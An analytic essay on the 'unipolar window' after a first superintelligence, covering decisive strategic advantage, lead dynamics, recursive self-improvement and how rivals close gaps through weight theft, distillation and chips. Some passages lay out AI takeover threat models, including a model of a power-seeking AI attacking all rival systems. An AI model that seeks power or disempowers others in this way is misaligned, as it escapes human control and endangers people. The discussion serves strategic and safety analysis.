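# A brief lead after the first superintelligence: blocking rivals or building safeguards

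## What it would mean to have superintelligence alone

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The company, state or coalition of states that builds it first may be the only one to have it for a time. This period has no settled name, but it can be described as a "unipolar window", by analogy with international relations, where a unipolar world has a single dominant power. Writers on AI strategy have proposed two main uses for this period. The leader could keep others from reaching the same level, or it could make AI systems and the world safer before others reach it.

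As of early October 2026, nobody has superintelligence. Several developers have frontier systems, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, with similar capabilities.

How far past human level a system must be to count as superintelligent is a matter of convention. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, leaving aside whether the machine is conscious, and he acknowledges that someone might doubt whether a single scale of intelligence exists. A system far below his standard could still upset the balance of power between states. Many copies of a system only somewhat better than the best human weapons designers and codebreakers might be enough.

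A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. If the second-best developer will match today's best system in eight months, the lead is eight months. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A developer that builds superintelligence first may gain nothing if the system is badly aligned, because it will pursue ends that nobody chose.

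### Being ahead and being able to dominate

Most discussions of such a lead rely on two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as given in Katja Grace's reading group notes, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The second is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would each qualify. A singleton need not be oppressive. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background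 conditions and that its inhabitants hardly notice.

Suppose a company's AI outperforms any human engineer and is eight months ahead of every other AI, and the company earns enormous sums. It still cannot dominate other states, because they have missile submarines at sea, and a new weapon that might neutralise those submarines needs factories, physical tests and soldiers who know how to use it. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* collects objections of this kind and adds that the leader's secrets may leak before the weapon is ready. Grace points out that copies of one AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties control different copies. She regards that as the usual outcome for a new technology.

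Suppose a government's AI finds a reliable way to disable every rival's missiles and data centres at once, with few deaths. The government then has a decisive strategic advantage. If it does not use the advantage, no singleton forms, the rivals keep working, and the advantage ends when they find a defence. People often cite the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a partial precedent for this restraint, though it is debatable whether the United States could have dominated the world then.

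Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability to halt everyone else's progress towards stronger technology and the plausible political will to do it. He argues that a terrorist group might use a weapon that kills 99% of humanity, but no democracy could treat it as an option. His definition is easier to apply to particular weapons, but an election or a coup can create the missing will overnight without any change in technology, and rivals who fear the leader will plan for that. Bostrom's definition accounts for this risk by separating means from will.

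The advantage a technology gives also depends on the world around it. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require much more than threatening destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

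### From Good to Amodei

The British statistician I. J. Good was the first to state the idea clearly. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Whether it ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

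Good's argument, as Chalmers restates it, starts from the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than humans at all intellectual activities is therefore better at designing machines, and can design one better than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on. Good called the result the "intelligence explosion", which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Chalmers says the sequence follows only if there are no "defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of inclination to continue, and active prevention. A leader that blocks its rivals would be a defeater of the last kind for them.

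Good wrote of "man" as the party that gains or loses by the machine. The question of which humans would own it became prominent later. In a 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. His 2014 book asked how far ahead of the second project the first would have to be to dictate the future. According to Grace's summary, the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, even a lead of a few months could matter, because a rival that started only slightly later might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

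The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He wrote that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is ten trillion dollars, which Christiano said in the discussion would still be a modest fraction of world output. But his figure depends heavily on the size of the project. Ten years later, the expected cost of building such an AI had risen to at least tens of billions of dollars, and a project with that budget would need a jump of some hundreds-fold to reach the same total. That is still a large jump, but it is closer to what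 people imagine when they speak of an intelligence explosion.

The later estimate comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for stricter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The world would be bipolar if China could get the chips, and "at least temporarily" unipolar if it could not, because only the United States and its allies would have such systems. He said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last, but he thought it might be possible to turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, because AI systems can eventually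 help make smarter AI systems.

Amodei did not expect the bipolar world to stay balanced. He thought that even at parity in AI, China might put more talent and capital into military uses and pull ahead "not just for AI but for everything". So both branches of his argument may end with one side ahead, and access to chips determines which. The news site 404 Media objected to that choice between sides in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. It pointed to the military contracts of American AI companies and asked why nobody was considering a world that declines to turn the technology into a weapon. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, though he said the controls were meant to prevent military dominance, not to avoid competition. Both points bear on whether anyone should want the lead, but neither refutes his conditional claim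 that a shortage of chips on one side would give the other a lead.

### Two uses and one deadline

Blocking rivals can mean anything from withholding chips to sabotage and force. The extreme case is what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, which Pimpale describes as using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects unilaterally. If blocking succeeds, the leader remains the only one with superintelligence.

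The second use of the lead is to do safety work in the time it provides, without trying to extend it. Some of this work is on the AI itself, such as testing it, aligning it and finding ways to stop it. Some is on the outside world, such as repairing vulnerable software before a hostile actor has a system that can exploit it. Both take time, so a lead is valuable even to a developer that doesn't seek to dominate. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that some forms of openness, such as publishing source code, could make the race to advanced AI closer, and that winning might then be incompatible with using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. A developer with an eight-month lead can use a method that takes three months and still be five months ahead. Slowing capability work in this way is known as "spending the lead".

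Bostrom later favoured a pause of this sort. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports his advice to move quickly until the capability exists and then wait, perhaps for weeks or months, before deploying it. Researchers would learn the most about safety when they first had a real system to study, and less as time went on. The pause is much easier to keep if nobody else can deploy in the meantime.

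Rivals may build their own superintelligence before the leader has finished either blocking them or building safeguards. Both efforts need the same time, staff and computers, and trying to block rivals may also provoke them into moving faster. A leader that tries some of both could lose its lead after alarming its rivals and only half-testing its systems.

### Who would hold it

A company could be the first to build a superintelligence. It would have no army or territory, and it would operate under the laws of a state that has both. In the discussion under Grace's notes, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious consequences. Bostrom likewise expected that large powers that foresaw an intelligence explosion might monitor the projects or take control of them. A company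 could also give up its exclusive position by selling access. Control of the system might also fall to one person within the company. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled it for a few hours could gain a decisive advantage.

Amodei had in mind a state or coalition that has superintelligence alone. He expected several American companies to have the necessary chips, so the unipolar world of his essay might contain several superintelligent systems with different owners. A country can therefore have the technology to itself while none of its companies does, and those companies may keep racing one another during the months their government regards as a safe lead. A coalition could also form by treaty. Pimpale gives the example of a joint international project with strong punishments for countries that defect, which would give its collective leadership a decisive advantage without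 open violence.

The remaining candidate is the AI system itself, if humans lose control of it. Bostrom thought that an AI system would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Humans hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he believed that many of the things that hold humans back do not apply to artificial systems.

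For this case the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have worked out how long a lead would have to be. They assume that the first system seeks power and prepares an attack on all potential equals as soon as it can, while the second prepares a defence. Let *LT* be the lag between the two systems' starts, *AT* the time an attack takes to plan and carry out, and *DT* the same for a defence. Each system also needs some time after its start before it can act at all. The model makes that time equal for both, so it cancels out. The first system ends up alone if

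*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The first system wins if its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence exceeds the time an attack takes. If defending takes longer than attacking, it wins even with no lag. In one of the paper's examples, the average lag is 15 units of time, a defence takes 3 and an attack takes 30. The lag and defence total only 18 units on average, and with the modest spread assumed around each number, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single survivor is close to certain. The paper leans towards high probabilities for a single survivor, partly because small investments in cyber conflict seem to favour the attacker, though it notes that larger ones may favour the defender. The model also assumes that an attack exists which permanently disempowers anyone without a defence, which is much of what sceptics of decisive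 advantage deny.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think a world with many superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than a world with only one. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a lone survivor also has only a 10% chance, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions with it. They concede that a long war among the systems could kill the humans caught in it. Their comparison also depends on the chances being fairly independent. Developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake, in which case a large population would offer little more protection than a single system.

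## How a lead of months could grow

A six-month lead puts a developer much further ahead technologically in a field where half a year brings several generations of products than in one where little changes in that time. The technological lead is how far the leader's systems outperform the rival's. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months might come to mean as large a technological lead as decades did before. But the leader would have to still be months ahead after the speed-up, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would be.

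### Thirty years at industrial speed

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) developed this idea into an argument from military history. A soft takeoff is a fast but continuous rise in AI capability, without a sudden jump by one project. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but argued there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

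He first asks how far ahead a state must be to defeat everyone else. He uses the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks a single ship of a new type could often have beaten a whole fleet of the old one.

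Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and the 30-year threshold is open to doubt. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its opponents fought mostly with weapons from a war that ended in 1989, yet the invasion still ended in political defeat. An army sent back in time would also soon run short of fuel and spare parts that the older economy couldn't supply.

The next step is a division. If progress runs 10 times faster than in the industrial era, 30 years of it takes 3 years. If it runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.3 years, or a little under four months. A lead passes the bar when

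lead × speed-up ≥ 30 years.

Kokotajlo describes a leading project whose lead narrows from a year to six months, and he mistakenly equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. His figures would fit a lead of 18 months. A six-month lead therefore reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster. A four-month lead is worth 3.3 to 33 years and reaches the threshold only at 90 times or more. For leads this short, his argument holds only if the speedup is near the top of Christiano's range.

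### Keeping ideas private

No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo had to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead. Sceptics had told him that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project discovers innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Each project can use everything public plus its own hoard.

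Suppose there are ten projects. The leader discovers 12 ideas a year, the other nine discover 10 each, no two projects discover the same idea, and every project publishes half of what it finds. The public pool then grows by 51 ideas a year. The leader gains those 51 plus 6 it keeps private, for a total of 57, while each rival gains the 51 plus 5 of its own, for a total of 56. The nine rivals together discover 90 ideas a year, but none of them can use all 90, so the leader's advantage over each rival grows by one idea a year. If the leader stops publishing, it still gains 57 ideas a year, but each rival gains only 50, so the gap grows by seven ideas a year instead of one.

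This depends on the leader keeping its research secret. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up 10 to 100 times but leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up as much. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does.

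Secrecy also costs money. Christiano objected that firms let others use their inventions because the income pays for more inventions. A project that sells nothing falls behind competitors that sell and reinvest, and if the economy is growing very fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year may be unable to afford it three years later. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can run at a loss for years. A company can also sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do, and a government can tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

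### A speed-up that everyone shares

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time, a mistake he said none of his critics had spotted.

The ten projects show the mistake. Suppose each publishes half its ideas and the leader is 28 ideas ahead. A rival that gains 56 ideas a year needs six months to reach the leader's current position. If every project then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 560 ideas a year and needs only 18 days to gain the same 28 ideas. After another year, the leader is 38 ideas ahead, which is about 25 days of work for the rival.

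In this case, the lead does not grow from months to decades. Eighteen days at ten times the speed equal six months at the old speed, the same lead the project had before.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas private. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, its lead in time shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader keeps its lead in time only to the extent that its own private work produces the speed-up. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, but he did not derive the figure.

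The correction brings him closer to Christiano, who expects progress to be gradual and widely shared. In KatjaGrace's reading group notes, Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology becomes more useful as more people use it. In wartime, the fear of strengthening an enemy limits such trade, but even then he expected allies to share until at most a handful of factions remained. But if AI research suddenly became far more important than anyone had foreseen, he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He considered this unlikely, and even less likely if people communicate clearly about what is coming.

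In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo replied that coalitions would be hard to form around AI because AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. The point about talent looks weaker now, because if Amodei is right that the most advanced systems will need millions of chips, rivals can combine their hardware even if their best researchers never meet.

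Christiano and Kokotajlo mostly agree about states. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this will take less and less time if progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo is imagining a company that takes over its own government through lobbying and activism, probably after its AI systems have taken over the company, so it would not need to defeat a state in war.

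### Gaps in earlier technology races

All of these arguments depend on an initial lead. In his 2014 book, Bostrom estimated the time gap between the first and second country to develop each of six Cold War technologies. The last column of the table divides 30 years by each gap, which gives how many times as fast as in the industrial era progress would have to be for a gap of that length to pass Kokotajlo's bar.

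| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 | 7 times |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 | 10 times |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 | 90 times |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 | 360 times |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 | 90 times |
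| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 | 6 times |

Three of the gaps are at least three years long and would meet the threshold at about ten times industrial speed. The other three are four months or less and would need a speed at or above the top of Christiano's range. So we can't tell from the historical record which kind of lead an AI project would have.

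The dates also mark single achievements, which can make two countries look closer than they were. The one-month gap in human spaceflight separates Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961 from Alan Shepard's flight in May, which was only suborbital. The United States did not put a person into orbit until February 1962.

Bostrom noted that followers often benefited from espionage, published information and knowing that the technology was possible. But a rival that has been using a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. Most of these technologies also needed factories and test sites, whereas a better algorithm may not. His closest example to an algorithm is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government codebreakers had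 known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret for years.

### When a fixed lag becomes a widening gap

In the ten-project example, everyone speeds up on the same day. If AI systems do the research, each project's speed depends on how good its own AI is, and the leader speeds up first. Let *A* be the level of a project's technology, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^ε,

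where *k* is a constant. The exponent ε is an elasticity. It gives the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the level rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* *A*^(ε − 1). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sort the possible outcomes by this exponent. If ε is below 1, growth slows as the level rises. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, which means exponential growth. Above 1 it keeps rising even if the project gets no more staff or computing power, and the economists call this self-sustaining acceleration.

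Suppose a rival follows the same curve half a year behind, and neither shares anything with the other. The rival's level starts at 1, and *k* is 1 per year.

| ε | Leader's level as a multiple of rival's, at the start | Leader and rival a year later | Leader's level as a multiple of rival's, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.06 and 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.48 and 2.72 | 1.65 |
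| 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 and 4 | 4 |

The rival stays six months behind. With an exponent of 0.5, diminishing returns shrink the leader's relative lead, although the absolute difference still grows from 0.56 to 0.81. With an exponent of 1.5, the leader goes from less than twice the rival's level to four times that level. Six months later, the leader's level under the formula is infinite, so some physical limit must have stopped the process before then.

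Some writers on the AI race overlook the middle row of the table. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a camp that expects AI systems doing AI research to make progress compound exponentially, after which any gap could only grow. But exponential growth alone leaves the leader ahead by a constant factor. For the factor to grow, progress must be faster than exponential, or the leader must have some further advantage, such as more chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of that camp, makes the same narrower claim as Bostrom, that a lead of months could be decisive *if* the intelligence explosion is rapid. The bottom row shows such a case.

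In an example from Bostrom's book, an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. People do most of the work of improving it for the first nine months, and the AI does most of it for the last three. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts doing most of the work.

Such an acceleration can also run out. In agriculture and semiconductors, past discoveries raise the pace of new ones with an exponent well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the two loops, and the total must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue. The AI loop weakens if research still has to wait for human judgement, computing power for experiments, or data,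 or if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the amount needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total roughly halves, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step. The leader reaches this limit first, but a rival six months behind catches up if the leader is still stuck there.

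The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as fast at practical work in the outside world. The leader's advantage in AI research could then grow quickly while its advantage in other fields hardly changed.

Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips for developing better AI, but this feedback loop is slower. A leader that keeps its best system to itself gives up some of that revenue, so Christiano's objection to hoarding applies here too.

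### How strong the feedback is in 2026

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

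The share of work that AI leads is different from the resulting speed-up. If Claude did the 26% of the work it leads instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, since people must check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. In September 2026 the company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

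Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

The economists use a return to research of 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models, and on that scale the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining quantity, which is how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from the gains engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore at about 60% of the strength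 it needs, though they see signs that it is getting stronger.

That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The economists also list a figure for algorithms improving tenfold a year across the whole training process, instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which present systems would already exceed. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the economists assumed but algorithms are not improving much faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

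The easiest improvements may also come first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and cites several researchers who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the same agents can do less next than their recent gains suggest, and a rival with similar agents can soon make the same gains.

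The pace of progress is a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback as a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The paper shows that when this number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, but this can begin before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. A leader could therefore start to pull away before its rivals, or even its own staff, noticed any change in speed.

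## How rivals close the gap

A leader can lose its lead even if its research never slows. Rivals may steal its model, train on its answers, read its papers, hire its staff, rediscover its methods or get more chips. Only the chips add computing power, which rivals need both to run a superintelligent system and to improve it.

### Stealing the weights

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that AI companies cannot currently stop a state from copying them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) The paper cites a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought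 to be at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix is likely to get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

The copying itself can be fast. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese company Z.AI is planning a model of about that size. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model is 3 terabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in under seven hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about nine months. But 3 terabytes fits on a portable drive, so an insider may not need the connection.

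A thief gets the leader's system as it was on the day of the theft, without the leader's later improvements, the staff who know how the system works, or the chips to run many copies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a thief needs enough skill to use and improve what it stole, but they note that AI systems can increasingly provide this expertise, including advice on how to host a stolen model.

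### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival needs only ordinary customer access to do this. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

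The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, relays interviews by the news site The Information that describe one method of distillation. A Chinese company gives the same question to an American model and to its own model, then has the American model criticise and correct the Chinese model's answer. It repeats this many times to improve its model. American companies have responded with countermeasures. Chinese developers say that when a question looks like distillation, the American models give shallower answers or pass the question to a weaker model, and that some OpenAI models give worse answers to an account that sends too many questions in an hour. Employees of Chinese companies say it has become almost impossible to extract a leading model's full reasoning.

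One source told The Information that DeepSeek internally estimates it is three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap would grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. If that is right, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. The estimate comes from a single anonymous source, but it is consistent with a delay at Z.AI. A source told Reuters that the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was delayed partly because of better safeguards.

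A distilled model may also be weak in areas where its developer did not or could not ask the original model enough questions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on offensive cyber tasks. A rival can only distil a system it can use, so a leader that keeps its superintelligence in-house prevents distillation.

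### Papers, people and rediscovery

A competitor can read a published method in a day, but training a model with it takes weeks or months and many chips. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are built, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. Papers often leave out the failed experiments and the engineering that makes a method work at scale, so competitors have to redo some of that work. A leader can slow its rivals by no longer publishing its methods, but it can't stop others from publishing theirs.

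Employees who move to another company bring much of the knowledge that published papers leave out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Three years later, its Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake OpenAI's GPT-4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A new company also has to raise money and buy chips, so departing employees can take years to build a rival. An established competitor that hires the same people can use their knowledge much sooner.

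China seems to have few chances to close the gap by recruiting researchers from the United States. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese AI companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their shortage of computing power leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. Still, the chief executive of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned from the United States, and the number of researchers who leave is a poor measure of how much those few can contribute.

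Rivals may also find the same methods independently. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that it took more than a year for a model with public weights, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not publish how it was trained. DeepSeek released the first strong reasoning model with public weights only four months later. We cannot tell from the dates alone how much of this was rediscovery and how much was copying. If a superintelligent system finds a method that no human researcher would, rivals may not be able to rediscover it until their own AI is nearly as good.

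### Getting more chips

Chinese developers have used American chips without importing them by renting capacity in other countries' data centres. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Chinese companies have also smuggled in Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to SBS.

Renting computing power abroad is much faster than building a chip industry, but it depends on foreign governments. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required a licence to supply US chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s, an older Nvidia AI chip. Amodei expects the most advanced systems to need millions of chips. Moonshot had already backed out of a 150-million-dollar deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, sources told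 The Information. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but a source told Reuters that Moonshot expects to take 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access. It is looking for capacity in Europe, so it may keep some access.

China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip has half the memory and about a twenty-fifth of the speed at the low-precision arithmetic used to run models. Huawei could try to compensate with more chips, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot get the best manufacturing equipment. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that electricity cannot substitute for chips.

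### How large the gaps are now

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its index and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

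This test favors the follower. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. If its score has to be strictly higher, the average delay is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

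Epoch has also measured how long each model stays at the top of the index. GPT-4 stayed there for 352 days. The median for the 17 models that have led since, up to June 2026, is about seven weeks. These times are a poor measure of a company's lead. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place after 96 days to o1, another OpenAI model, and Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

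For American and Chinese developers, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. It treated models within one index point of each other as equal. These data run to about the end of 2025, and estimates for 2026 vary:

- In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which the developers could not have trained on.
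- In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier.
- In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that in aggregate it was at least four months behind, and probably six.
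- In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at just 3%, as The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports. This was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench.

A percentage like the last one cannot be converted into months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test that most leading models do well on. CAISI's result is the most careful, because it covers several fields and includes unseen tests. Together, the estimates suggest a gap of about six months, though anything from four to nine is plausible. The gap may be widening. By late November, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47, though a recent change in method accounts for part of the difference.

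The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capability.

### Why these gaps may not last through an intelligence explosion

The measured gaps are between products. If an intelligence explosion took place inside one company, the company might never sell its most important systems. Rivals could not then distil them, and neither Epoch nor anyone else outside the company could measure how far ahead they were.

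The routes also differ in speed. A thief can copy weights within hours, but a researcher who changes employer may need months to be useful, and a new chip factory takes years to build. In Bostrom's example, the last stage of the takeoff lasts only three months. In that time, a rival would gain almost nothing from hiring or from building its own chips, but theft would still work.

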